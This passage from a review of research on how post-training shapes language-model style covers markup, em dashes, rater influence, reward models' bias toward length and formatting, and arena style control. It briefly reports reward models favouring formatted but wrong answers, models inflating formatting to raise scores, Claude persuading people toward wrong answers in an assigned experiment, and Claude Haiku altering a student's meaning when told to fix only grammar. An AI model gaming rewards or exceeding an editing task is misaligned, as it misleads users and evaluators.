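The models' different baselines add to the uncertainty. Mahapatra compared the OLMo models with a sample of Dolma, their training data, and most of the others with a sample of the Pile, another collection. Headings are about 800 times rarer in the Dolma sample than in the Pile sample. Against the Pile sample, the aligned OLMo model's rate of headings would be less than 3 times the baseline instead of 2,097 times. The rate would still rise from base to aligned OLMo, because both models have the same baseline, but the rise would affect the average very differently.

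The one average that fell is no more reliable than the others. "Delve into" had a ratio of about 178 in the Llama 3.1 base model and accounted for over half of that model's average. The phrase appears roughly 18 times in the 30-million-token Pile sample, so a few more or fewer occurrences would change the ratio a lot. The Mistral comparison also pairs version 0.3 of the base model with version 0.2 of the aligned model.

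Mahapatra's evidence is better for the claim that the task matters. All four base models in the pairs also overused the features when given an essay question, by 3 to 12 times on average. Anyone who compares an assistant's essays with a general sample of human writing will therefore mistake some essay conventions for effects of alignment.

Other experiments confirm that context has a strong influence. In their main comparison, Anand and colleagues gave the base models the opening of a text and the aligned models an instruction to write, say, a news article about a given event with that opening. This difference in prompts could account for some of the difference in style. To check this, the researchers gave both models in each of three pairs the same plain text to continue. Detectors still flagged the aligned models more often, by 90 percentage points for Gemma 2 9B, 51 for Llama 3.1 8B and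 31 for Qwen2.5 7B. The gap for Qwen is substantial, but far smaller than the 89 points measured with Pangram across all models in the main comparison.

Anand and colleagues also changed the internal state of the aligned models. A model represents each token as a long list of numbers, which every layer updates. The researchers averaged these lists for an aligned model and for its base model. The difference between the two averages defines a direction in the model's internal space. They then had the aligned model write again while they removed the part of its internal state that lay along this direction. The prompts stayed the same, so the task couldn't explain any change in style.

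Removing directions that separate an aligned model from its base reduced the share of text that Pangram flagged as AI-written by 73 to 98 percentage points in seven of eleven models. Removing random directions, tested in four of the models, changed the share by less than 2 points. Many of the altered texts stayed on the same topic but were more direct and had lost their headings and polished phrases. The removed directions therefore cause much of the recognizable style in those seven models.

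Removing the direction had little effect on OLMo 3 7B and Tülu 3 8B, where the share of text that Pangram flagged fell by only about 6 points, and it barely worked on the smallest Qwen model. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct comes from the same base model as Tülu 3 8B, and Pangram originally flagged almost all the text of both, but removing the direction lowered Llama's share by 73 points. Whether the style is concentrated in one direction therefore seems to depend on the details of post-training.

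The direction may also encode more than style. A judge model scored the altered texts about three-quarters of a point lower than the originals on five-point scales for fluency and relevance, and stronger removal lowered the scores further. The direction may also partly encode the format of the request, because the researchers gave the base and aligned models different kinds of prompt when measuring it.

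### Other genres and another language

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* extends the comparison to more models and to Czech. Its method resembles that of Reinhart and colleagues. It gives models the first 500 words of a text and compares their continuations with the rest of the original. But it combines Biber's features into six scales, or dimensions. One runs from involved writing, such as personal letters, to informational writing. Another runs from references that depend on the situation ("over there", "yesterday") to explicit ones.

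Even a human author's style drifts in the course of a text. On average, the second halves of the English originals were more informational than the first. The researchers therefore divide a model's average distance from the human text on dimension $d$ by the standard error of the difference between the two human halves:

$$b_d = \frac{\text{average of } (v_d^{\text{human}} - v_d^{\text{model}})}{\text{SE}_d}$$

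If the standard error on a dimension is 0.5 and a model's continuations are on average 10 points from the human ones, the model scores 20 on that dimension. The overall score is the length of the vector of dimension scores, $B = \sqrt{b_1^2 + b_2^2 + \cdots}$, and a lower score means a closer imitation.

In English, the 405-billion-parameter base model Llama 3.1 imitated human writing best. Overall, its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two halves of the human texts differed from each other. The much older base model davinci-002 also did well, especially on explicit reference, where most models failed. The other models mostly wrote more informational prose with more explicit reference than the humans did, which fits the noun-heavy style that Reinhart and colleagues found. Most also wrote less abstract prose, as measured on a dimension that counts agentless passives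 as abstract.

The size of the shift depends on genre. The study compared two versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, one that simply continues text and one for chat. Humour, mystery, romance and general fiction shifted on the involved and narrative dimensions, while press and academic texts changed little. An average over all genres would have hidden this difference. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of post-training, because OpenAI had already trained the text-continuing version on human feedback.

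GPT-3.5 Turbo's style also depended on the prompt. When the researchers put ChatGPT's long system prompt before the text instead of a short request to continue it, the model's style changed a lot in every genre, without any further training. It became closer to the style of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short request. Varying the randomness of the models' word choices had no systematic effect.

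Czech texts shifted much further than English ones. The best model in Czech, Claude 3 Opus, had an overall score of about 40, only slightly below the worst English scores. Most models again shifted in a similar direction, though the Czech dimensions can't be matched one by one with the English ones. The size of the gap calls for some caution because the Czech score combines eight dimensions and the English score six, and because a standard error depends on how many texts a collection contains as well as on how stable they are.

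It remains unclear whether post-training caused the shift in Czech, because the researchers found no base model that worked properly in the language. Llama and davinci-002 couldn't produce usable Czech, and the only alternative was the text-continuing version of GPT-3.5 Turbo.

### Newer models

Newer models weren't always better imitators in that benchmark. In *More Aligned, Less Diverse?*, Gude, Santos-Ríos and colleagues (2026) compared Llama, Falcon and Mistral base models from 2023 with newer aligned models such as GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Qwen 2.5. All of them wrote opening paragraphs for *New York Times* articles from the headline and the first three words.

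Gude and colleagues analysed the sentences with a hand-built grammar of English that identifies each construction and each grammatical type of word. They then borrowed two measures of diversity from ecology, treating constructions as species. If $p_i$ is the share of construction $i$, the Shannon and Simpson indices are

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \qquad\qquad D = 1 - \sum_i p_i^2$$

The Simpson index $D$ is the chance that two constructions drawn at random are of different kinds. A writer who uses four constructions equally often has $H = 1.39$ and $D = 0.75$. A writer who uses one of them 85% of the time and the other three 5% each has $H = 0.59$ and $D = 0.27$, although both use the same four.

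Journalists used the most varied constructions, followed by the older base models and then the newer aligned models. The older base models used the most varied grammatical types of word, ahead of the journalists, but the newer models had lost much of that diversity. The journalists' writing hardly changed between 2023 and 2025.

The newer models again favoured participial phrases, such as "killing all on board", along with coordinated nouns and nouns with modifiers. They also tended to leave out names, dates and measurements. Gude and colleagues suspect this is because newer models are more careful to avoid factual errors. A headline and three words contain few facts, so a model can either invent details or stay vague.

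This comparison can't isolate the effect of post-training, because the two groups of models also differ in family, size and training data. Their prompts differed too, since the base models only had to continue the text, while the aligned ones had to act as professional journalists and write a paragraph of several sentences. The study also covers only news. Its results agree with those from the Llama pairs, but those pairs are better evidence that post-training causes the difference.

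For the models of 2026, Clark, Martin and Mahowald (2026), in *Why is AI-generated language so hard to understand?*, looked at features that are known to slow readers down. They studied nine recent models, among them Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K2.5, in conversations, coding sessions and student-style essays. Their features include:

| Feature | Example |
|---|---|
| Noun pressed into service as a verb | "calendar it" |
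| Lifeless subject with a verb for living things | "The whole conversation is eating its own tail." |
| Three or more nouns in a row | "horror movie soundtrack generator" |
| Relative clause without an optional "that" | "the house the contractors built" |

Clark and colleagues compared the models' writing with human writing and with paraphrases of the models' own sentences, made by machine-translating each sentence into Japanese and back. The translation roughly preserves the meaning, so if a feature disappears, the model could have avoided it. But translation also replaces unusual wording with common wording, and would do the same to a person's sentences, so the comparison with human writing is more important. All nine models used inanimate subjects with verbs that normally describe living things more often than people did, and also used rare word combinations more often. Most of them also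 strung more nouns together in conversation.

In the study's tests of Olmo 3 7B, the excess of rare word combinations relative to the paraphrases grew from the base model to the aligned model and again to the reasoning model, which resembled the nine recent models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the effects were small or absent in both the base and aligned versions. Yet Llama 3's aligned models differed greatly from human writing on Reinhart and colleagues' features, so the newer patterns seem to have developed separately.

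Clark and colleagues suggest that the cause is training on mathematics, code and other problems with checkable answers, which rewards correct results but not readability. A model under pressure to use fewer tokens would learn to drop optional words and compress phrases. They tested part of this idea by training a language model with a penalty on length. It learned to prefer shorter constructions even where these were less like human usage, and the preference spread to constructions that hadn't appeared in the training. This shows that pressure for brevity can produce such habits, but not that it did so in the commercial models, whose makers don't publish their full training methods.

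Individual habits can grow quickly from one model generation to the next. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) counted the phrase "rather than" in research papers that models wrote. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol used it in every paper, and far more often than GPT-4o did. Three recent Claude models used it in nearly every paper. Habits can also recede. In 19 of 21 comparisons by Clark and colleagues, Claude Opus 5.5 scored lower than its predecessor, Opus 5, on features that make text hard to read.

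## Why do answers come with headings, lists and a polished tone?

Comparing base and aligned models shows that post-training changes how they write, but not which part of the process is responsible. A model's headings might come from web pages in its first phase of training, from example answers it later imitated, from raters who liked tidy answers, or from a deliberate choice by the developer. More than one of these explanations can be right, and some have better evidence than others.

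### Markup in the training text

Most assistants format their answers in Markdown, a plain-text notation in which a hash sign marks a heading, double asterisks make a phrase bold and a hyphen begins a list item. Much of the web also uses it, including documentation on the code-sharing site GitHub and answers on Stack Exchange. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) argues that base models learn to divide text into marked units, and that post-training then amplifies or suppresses this habit.

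The argument centres on the em dash. Markdown uses hyphens and rows of dashes to mark boundaries, and an em dash marks a boundary inside a sentence. A model told to avoid Markdown has to drop its headings, but it can keep em dashes because they are ordinary punctuation rather than Markdown.

Freeburg asked twelve aligned models for 1,000-word essays on everyday topics, then repeated the request with an instruction to write flowing prose without Markdown. Most models wrote ten essays each way. Some of the rates per 1,000 words were:

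| Model | Em dashes | Em dashes when told to avoid Markdown | Headings, list items and bold phrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 | 6.27 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 | 0.96 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 | 1.47 |
| GPT-4o | 4.12 | 2.68 | 5.38 |
| GPT-5.4 | 1.43 | 0.29 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.91 |

The instruction removed nearly all the markup from every model, but GPT-4.1 kept most of its em dashes. In a further test, it still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words when told not to use any. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, ranging from 0.33 to 17.12, so even GPT-4.1's rate falls within the range of human writing.

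In these figures, models that use more markup don't always use more em dashes. Claude Opus 4.6 used many dashes and little markup, while the small Llama model used some markup and no dashes. If the dash is a remnant of Markdown, something else must control how often it appears. Freeburg thinks post-training does, but also discusses two other possible sources of the habit: nineteenth-century books in the training text, and raters who associate dashes with educated writing. The experiment can't rule out either.

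Only one comparison includes a base model. In ten essays, the Llama 3.1 8B base model produced 28 markup features and four em dashes, while the aligned version produced 5 markup features and no em dashes in the same number of essays. Post-training seems to have reduced markup here, contrary to the usual account. But a single essay with a long list could supply most of the 28. The aligned model's count was also unstable, since it averaged 1.91 features per essay in the main experiment, or about 19 in ten essays.

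The pair supports the idea that models can produce markup before post-training, as does Mahapatra's finding that base models overuse headings and lists in essays. But the pair is too small a sample to show whether post-training usually adds or removes markup.

### The raters' words and dialect

Developers often hire raters in countries where labour is cheap and English is one of several languages spoken. The raters' taste in words and tone could carry over to the model.

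Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, first looked for words that might have spread this way. They gave the base and aligned versions of Llama 3.2 3B the first halves of 9,853 biomedical abstracts and compared the continuations. The aligned model used "nuanced" 51.4 times per million words, compared with 0.6 for the base model, and "firstly" 119.2 times, compared with 2.4. The ratios for the rarest words are unreliable, because 0.6 per million is only one or two occurrences in the base model's 2.3 million words. But the aligned model used 814 words significantly more often than the base model, and all but one of them were also more common in its continuations than in the real abstracts.

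To find out whether people like these words, Juzek and Ward had the aligned model write many versions of the same abstracts. They discarded versions containing the best-known machine words, such as "realm", and kept 30 pairs that matched in length but differed greatly in how many of these words they contained. They recruited 400 people, most in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia, to choose between the versions. After excluding careless participants and hurried ratings, they had 4,039 ratings, and 52.4% favoured the version with more of the words.

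The preference is slight but unlikely to be due to chance. In the reward-model formula given earlier, a 52.4% chance of being preferred corresponds to a lead of about 0.1 points. Over many rounds of reinforcement learning, even a small lead could greatly change a model's vocabulary. Juzek and Ward didn't train a model on their ratings, so this effect is an inference. The aligned Llama model had also learned from example answers, and it could have picked up the same words there without any rater preferring them.

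Raters' own dialect might also affect a model's style. Chooi (2026), in *Stylistic Transfer from Annotator Communities to Large Language Models*, looked for signs of Nigerian English in two generations of Llama. Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023. The data company Scale AI closed its rating platform to workers in Nigeria in March 2024, and Meta released Llama 3.1 that July. Chooi infers that Nigerian raters probably worked on Llama 2 but not on Llama 3.1. No public record confirms either point.

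Chooi counted pairs of neighbouring words in the models' answers and in collections of Nigerian and US writing. The Jensen-Shannon distance between two sets of counts is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they have no pairs in common:

| Model | Distance from Nigerian English | Distance from US English | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B, base | 0.6913 | 0.7062 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 2 13B, aligned | 0.6946 | 0.7128 | 0.0182 |
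| Llama 3.1 8B, base | 0.6915 | 0.7064 | 0.0149 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, aligned | 0.7091 | 0.7224 | 0.0133 |

Post-training moved both models away from both kinds of English. Llama 2 moved further from the US collection than from the Nigerian one, which widened the difference between the two distances by 0.0033. For Llama 3.1, that difference shrank by 0.0016. The models moved in opposite directions only in this relative sense, and both changes are very small compared with the distance of 0.66 between the Nigerian and US collections. The collections also contain different kinds of text, so a model could seem more Nigerian because it wrote about subjects similar to those in the Nigerian collection.

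The word pairs behind the shift are more suggestive. After post-training, Llama 2 favoured "it is" and "is not", while Llama 3.1 favoured "it's". Llama 2's preference fits the formal register of Nigerian writers of English, who tend to use few contractions. Llama 3.1's preference shows that post-training doesn't always make a model more formal. But Meta changed much else between the two releases, including the example answers, and Chooi acknowledges that this could explain the result.

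"Delve" is the word people most often trace to Nigerian raters, but the evidence for it is the weakest. It appears 5 times in the Nigerian collection of about 400,000 words, roughly four times the US rate. The aligned Llama 2 model used it 7 times and the aligned Llama 3.1 model 12 times, although Llama 3.1 supposedly had no Nigerian raters. Chooi draws no conclusion from such small numbers.

### Rewards for length and formatting

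There is better evidence that reward models favour long and formatted answers, because researchers can train these models themselves and change one thing at a time.

*A Long Way to Go* (Singhal, Xu and colleagues, 2023) examines how much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from longer answers. The researchers trained 7-billion-parameter Llama models on three preference datasets. On WebGPT, which contains questions with answers compared by people, training raised the average answer length from 100 tokens to 230. When the researchers compared answers of similar length from before and after training, only 2% of the gain in reward remained, so nearly all of it had come from writing more. The same comparison left 27% of the gain on a set of conversations and 53% on technical questions from Stack Exchange.

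Next they replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length. With a target of $L$ tokens, the reward for an answer $y$ was

$$R(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

If the target is 156 tokens, an answer of that length earns a reward of 1 and an answer half as long earns 0.5. Singhal and colleagues used simulated judges, built on OpenAI models, to compare the trained models' answers with answers from the model before reinforcement learning. On WebGPT, the judges preferred the length-trained model's answers in 56% of comparisons and those of a model trained with a normal reward model in 58%. On the conversations, the figures were 64% and 63%.

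The judges were responding to more than length, however. The length-trained model's WebGPT answers averaged 118 tokens. When the researchers took the longest of eight answers from the original model, the average was 141 tokens, but the win rate was only 48%. Training for length had evidently improved the answers in other ways. Singhal and colleagues suggest that a penalty for drifting too far from the original model discouraged repetition, so the model could lengthen its answers only by describing more.

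Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) extended the question to formatting in *From Lists to Emojis*. In votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare the answers of two anonymous models, the winning answers averaged 192 words and the losing ones 160. In a collection of comparisons judged by GPT-4, the averages were 325 and 239. Both the visitors and GPT-4 tended to choose answers with bold text and lists. Only GPT-4 tended to choose answers with emojis and links.

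Answers that win comparisons may contain better information as well as more formatting, so Zhang and colleagues made pairs that differed only in format, for example by removing the bold from an answer. GPT-4 Turbo chose the bold version 89.5% of the time and, in similar tests, the version with a list 75.75% of the time. Of six open models that score or compare answers, five favoured the bold version in more than three-quarters of the pairs.

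They then tested how easily a reward model picks up such a preference. From a set of training pairs they removed every example containing bold text or lists, and then put back a few in which the formatted answer always won. The table gives the share of test pairs in which the trained reward model scored the formatted version higher:

| Biased pairs added | Prefers bold | Prefers lists |
|---|---|---|
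| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |

Here, 0.7% is at most about 500 pairs. In a similar test with 0.7% bold pairs and 1.4% list pairs, *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) measured preferences of 89.0% for bold text and 92.5% for lists. Formatting may be easy to learn because reward models detect it early in their processing. *SteerRM* (2026) found internal features that respond to the asterisks around bold text, and similar features in different reward models.

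Language models trained on these rewards exaggerate the preference. Zhang and colleagues used their reward models to further train Llama 3 8B Instruct, which already used many lists and a lot of bold text. After this training it used even more, including when the reward model was trained on the filtered data. Models can raise their score more easily by adding formatting than by improving an explanation.

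Developers have since tried to remove the preference for length and have sometimes overcorrected. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models on school mathematics. Each model chose between a wrong solution and a correct one that was either about as long or padded to more than twice the length. A reward model that ignored length would choose the correct solution equally often in both cases. The oldest did no better than chance when the lengths were similar but usually chose the correct solution when it was padded. Several newer ones did worse when the correct solution was padded, sometimes scoring the short wrong one above it. Fein and colleagues attribute this to training data selected to discourage wordiness.

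Results from ordinary conversations are different. In *BiasReducer*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) collected Chatbot Arena votes in which people preferred the shorter answer even though it had no more formatting than the other. Five reward models agreed with these votes in only 20.3% to 50.7% of cases. The figures don't measure the models' normal accuracy, because Liu and colleagues chose cases where style and preference conflicted, and some of the votes may have been poor judgments. But random scoring would have produced 50% agreement, and most of the five models were well below that. A reward model can apparently mark down a padded mathematical solution and still favour the longer of two chat answers.

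Liu and colleagues reduced a reward model's dependence on length and similar attributes by adjusting only its last layer, which turns the internal state into a score. Agreement in the conflicting cases rose by 18 percentage points on average. Language models trained with an adjusted reward model became less wordy, and another model rated the quality of their answers about the same.

### What developers choose

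Some of the style is deliberate. GPT-5.4 used no markup and few em dashes in Freeburg's essays, whereas GPT-4.1 used plenty of both, so OpenAI must have changed something between the two. Freeburg cites a post in which Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, acknowledged that it had adjusted ChatGPT's use of em dashes to suit its users.

Developers also choose the example answers that a model imitates, and they have a practical reason to prefer a uniform style. In *SCAR*, Li, Hua and colleagues (2024) had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite human answers to questions from the LIMA collection, keeping their content, and also answer the same questions from scratch. Its answers were more alike in form than the human ones, with regular bullet points and recurring transitional phrases. The researchers then trained a copy of the Llama 3 8B base model on each set and compared the copies with GPT-4 on open-ended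 questions. The copy trained on human answers won 1.9% of comparisons, the one trained on rewritten answers 3.6% and the one trained on GPT-3.5's own answers 5.7%.

These win rates are adjusted for length, but the judge was another language model and may have scored the familiar style higher. Programming tests avoid this problem because they check whether the code works. A Llama model for code solved 26.6% of problems after training on human answers, 29.8% after training on rewritten ones and 31.0% after training on GPT-3.5's own. It solved only 26.4% after training on a weaker model's answers, which were uniform in style but often wrong, so uniform style didn't compensate for bad content.

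A developer who acts on results like these will train a model on an existing assistant's answers, and the model will learn to use bullet points as that assistant does, whether or not any rater prefers them.

### Separating style from substance

*Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes how RM-Bench, a benchmark for reward models, tests whether style affects their judgments. Every question has a correct and an incorrect answer, and each answer comes in a short version, a detailed plain-text version and a detailed Markdown version. In the easy part of the test, the correct answer has the more elaborate style, and in the hard part the incorrect one does. A reward model that responded only to substance would do well on both, but the five that Liu and colleagues tested averaged 52.5% on the hard part, which is close to guessing.

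People who vote on live conversations don't see matched versions of the same answer, so researchers adjust for style statistically. AlpacaEval, a benchmark in which a language model compares answers with those of a reference model, introduced a correction for length in 2024. Chatbot Arena then adapted the correction for its rankings and extended it to cover formatting.

Chatbot Arena rates models with the *Bradley-Terry model*, which turns the results of many pairwise contests into a strength for each contestant. The reward-model formula given earlier is the same model applied to single answers. Style control adds one term:

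$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = s(a - b + g \times d), \qquad s(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are the strengths of the two models, $d$ is the difference in style between their answers, and the weight $g$ measures how much style affects votes. The logistic function $s$ turns the total into the probability that A wins. If the models are equally strong, $g = 0.25$ and $d = 1$, style alone raises A's chance of winning from 50% to 56%. If B is stronger by 0.25, A's style advantage cancels B's lead and each model has a 50% chance.

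A computer estimates the strengths and the weight together from all the votes. This is possible because the same model writes longer answers in some contests than in others. If it tends to win more often when its answer is longer, the estimate of $g$ rises. The adjusted ranking uses only the strengths.

Chatbot Arena calculates $d$ for length by dividing the difference between the two answers' token counts by their sum. Answers of 300 and 100 tokens give 200/400, or 0.5. It then rescales the result so that 1 is a typical difference across all contests. In the weights it published in 2024, length (0.249) mattered far more than list items (0.031), headings (0.024) or bold text (0.019).

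Those weights don't hold for every group of voters. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had ten AI agents post-train the same Nvidia base model, then asked people to compare the results in two rounds of voting. Between the first round and the second, the weight for bold text fell from 0.223 to −0.007, while the weight for length rose from 0.169 to 0.394. Long answers usually have more formatting, so the calculation can't reliably separate the effect of length from the effect of formatting.

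### How rankings change

Chatbot Arena's leaderboard has adjusted scores for style by default since May 2025, according to Huang and colleagues. In their own first round of voting, the longer answer won 72% of the votes that picked a winner. Nvidia's official aligned version led the best agent-trained model by 1,182 points to 1,161, but adjusting for style cut that lead to one point, 1,095 to 1,094.

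Some changes are much larger. Compar:IA, an arena run by the French government, also applies style control by default. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, recorded these positions on its live leaderboard of 112 models in July 2026:

| Model | Rank without style control | Rank with style control |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
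| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

Zilinskas and colleagues also analysed 137,113 earlier votes on 116 models. When one answer had more bold text than the other by a typical amount, its odds of winning were 19% higher, which turns an even chance into about 54%. The increase was 9.1% for headings and 6.6% for lists. Adjusting also for length, vocabulary and sentence structure reduced the figure for bold to 11.0% and left lists with no detectable effect. In the same analysis, varied vocabulary was associated with 16.8% higher odds, more than any kind of formatting. Adjusting for everything they measured moved 36 models by ten or more places in the ranking.

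First place may seem more believable for GPT-5.3 than 47th only in light of prior expectations, so Zilinskas and colleagues tested the adjusted ranking independently by comparing it with seven benchmarks of ability. Across 38 models in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the original ranking correlated with the index at 0.717, the ranking adjusted for formatting at 0.703 and the fully adjusted one at 0.635. Adjusting for formatting lowered the correlation with all seven benchmarks, but each drop could be due to chance. GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium weren't among the 38 models, so the comparison can't settle their positions.

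Zilinskas and colleagues therefore recommend publishing both rankings. The adjusted ranking estimates how a model would do if all answers were presented the same way, but users see each answer as the model presented it.

### Is a preference for structure a bias?

A numbered list may help a reader who needs one step from a long set of instructions. If better models also organize their answers better, style control removes some of their real quality from the ranking. A formatted answer may also be easier to use than an unformatted one with the same content, so 50% is not always the right result when the two are compared.

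Voters seem to judge formatting by the task. When Zilinskas and colleagues sorted the French votes by task, more bold text went with 38.9% higher odds of winning for advice and 34.7% higher odds for summaries. For translation the estimate was negative, but too uncertain to rule out no effect. Code blocks went with 13.1% higher odds in programming and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks. These figures are tentative because the researchers sorted the tasks by keywords and haven't checked the method, but they are hard to explain if voters simply like decoration.

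Length can also be useful. In Huang and colleagues' second round, each agent received the votes on its model and had three more days to improve it. One model's median answer grew from 61 tokens to 508, and the rating gap between it and Nvidia's official version shrank from 207 points to 35. The ratings were already adjusted for length and formatting, so the longer answers probably also had better content.

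Other results look more like superficial judgment. In the French votes, a typical difference in bold text was associated with 30.1% higher odds after a single exchange but only 7.4% after a longer conversation. People may rely less on appearance once they have read more, although those who continue a conversation may differ from those who don't. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that it would take an experiment that varies the presentation and keeps the content fixed to tell how much formatting helps readers and how much it biases them.

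RM-Bench already comes close to such an experiment for reward models. On its hard part, the models that Liu and colleagues tested chose the more elaborate but wrong answer nearly half the time, even though being easier to read doesn't make a wrong answer better.

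## Do aligned models avoid extreme wording?

Wording can be extreme in at least three ways. It can be vulgar, hostile or strongly emotional. It can express total certainty, as "absolutely" does. It can also state a position at the end of a scale, such as "strongly disagree". People often describe the prose of aligned models as tidy and moderate, but a model could avoid one kind of extreme wording and still use the others.

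"That damn bridge is absolutely the worst in the county" is extreme in all three ways. Each rewrite below changes only one of them:

| Sentence | Vulgar word | Total certainty | Rating of the bridge, from 1 (worst) to 5 (best) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That damn bridge is absolutely the worst in the county." | yes | yes | 1 |
| "That bridge is absolutely the worst in the county." | no | yes | 1 |
| "That damn bridge is probably the worst in the county." | yes | no | 1 |
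| "That damn bridge is absolutely average." | yes | yes | 3 |

Researchers measure the first kind by counting words from a list of vulgar or emotional terms, or by using a program that scores how positive or negative a text is. They measure certainty by counting maximizers. The original sentence has one maximizer in ten words, a density of 10 per 100. To measure position, they ask a person or a model to rate it on a numerical scale.

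Word counts ignore context, so "absolutely" counts as a maximizer even in "I'm not absolutely sure." The original sentence would get a low sentiment score, but the score wouldn't show whether "damn" or "worst" lowered it.

### Vulgar and emotional words

Aligned models avoid obscenities. When Reinhart and colleagues had models continue human texts, the aligned ones used certain obscenities less than a hundredth as often as people did, though this figure doesn't measure swearing in general. The texts included fiction, blogs and film scripts, so the models avoided these words even in genres that allow them. The base models' vocabulary was closest to people's, which suggests that post-training is the main cause.

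The same aligned models overused other words for strong feelings. GPT-4o Mini used "palpable" at 145 times the human rate. The smaller aligned Llama model used "unease" at 101 times the human rate and "pang" at 29 times. Reinhart and colleagues think experts in many genres would find such prose overwritten or sentimental.

Aligned models do not seem to flatten emotion in general. In *Voice Under Revision*, van Nuenen (2026) asked GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to improve 300 personal stories, including Reddit posts and transcripts of spoken memories, while preserving their meaning. All three models raised the density of emotion words, by 14.4% on average. GPT-5.4 changed one writer's description of a break-up from "I'm absolutely broken" to "I am absolutely broken", keeping both the emotion and the maximizer "absolutely".

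Some of the increase may be a side effect of denser prose, because the rewrites also had 8.4% fewer function words, such as "the" and "of". If function words made up 55% of a story, a cut of that size would reduce them to about 50% and raise the share of all other words by roughly a tenth. Emotion words would then make up a larger share of the text even if the model added none. The count also treats mild and strong emotion words the same, so it can't show that the feelings became more intense.

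Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, found larger increases in emotional wording in student essays. They used 86 essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Each student had revised the essay after comments from an expert, and the researchers asked three models to revise the same first drafts. The models used 37–54% more positive words than the drafts and 24–38% more negative ones. The students' own revisions typically changed the use of each category of emotional words by less than 5%.

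The claim that models flatten writing is better supported if flattening means a loss of immediacy. In the model rewrites van Nuenen studied, contractions fell by 31% and first-person pronouns by 9%. The rewrites also had fewer clauses in which the narrator did or saw something, and more phrases such as "looking back". A story can therefore contain more emotion words and still have a more distant narrator. Asking the models to preserve the author's voice and emotional tone reduced the change in emotion words by about 55%, but the change in first-person pronouns by only 10–15%.

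*DSIPA* (2026), a method for detecting machine-written text, has a model rewrite texts in a neutral tone and compares their sentiment before and after. The sentiment of human texts changes more than that of machine texts. Machine texts may change less because they are more neutral to begin with, or because the model doing the rewriting already favours their style.

### Words of total certainty

Most of the evidence that aligned models can sound more certain than people comes from an experiment on persuasion. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,242 people in the United States, 888 to take a quiz of ten two-choice questions and 354 to act as persuaders. Some quiz takers worked alone, while others chatted with a human persuader or with Claude 3.5 Sonnet before answering. On each question, the persuader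 had to argue for either the correct or the wrong answer, chosen at random. The most accurate quiz takers and the most successful human persuaders earned a £10 bonus.

Quiz takers chose the answer that the persuader argued for in the following shares of cases:

| Persuader's goal | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human persuaders |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Wrong answer | 45.7% | 35.4% |
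| Overall | 67.5% | 59.9% |

A second study used DeepSeek v3 instead of Claude. DeepSeek did better than the first study's human persuaders only when arguing for wrong answers.

The researchers counted hedges, boosters and maximizers in about 10,000 chats. Per word, people hedged roughly 40% more often than the models. The models used far more maximizers, though these were still rare. Claude used about 0.15 more per 100 words than people did and wrote about 70 words per question, which amounts to one extra maximizer in about every ten chats.

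The count probably understates Claude's certainty, because the list contains only eight maximizers and omits "definitely", which the paper itself gives as an example of one. Claude uses the word repeatedly in the published chats, as in "this is definitely The Scream". Claude used fewer boosters than people did, but that count is harder to interpret because the list includes "so", "right" and "well", which have many other uses.

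Sounding certain may have helped Claude persuade. A statistical analysis links about 1.4 points of its roughly 8-percentage-point advantage to maximizers, but finds no detectable contribution from hedging less. Nobody varied the maximizers while keeping the rest of the message the same, so they may accompany something else that persuades. DeepSeek used maximizers more often than Claude and was less persuasive overall.

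The prompt may partly explain this style. It asked for very short, casual messages and ruled out disclaimers and apologies, which left less room for doubt. It also gave the model the correct answer to each factual question, so Claude had no need to hedge when arguing for the truth. But the human persuaders had the same goal and the same information, and could earn money by succeeding. The style instructions might explain the difference between them and the models, but the goal alone can't.

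The experiment can't separate the effect of the prompt from the models' usual style, because the same models didn't also answer the same questions without trying to persuade anyone. It also had no base models, so it can't show what post-training contributed. It does show that aligned models will use the language of total certainty when the task calls for it. Post-training also teaches models to follow instructions, so the same training can produce cautious advice or confident advocacy, depending on the prompt.

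Models sometimes make a text more certain when nobody has asked them to persuade. In one text from Abdulhai and colleagues' collection, a student concluded that "perhaps America is not ready for self-driving cars". Claude Haiku was told to correct only the grammar, but it removed "perhaps" and added a condition that the student hadn't mentioned. The researchers chose this example to illustrate the problem, so it doesn't show how often such changes happen.

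### The ends of a rating scale

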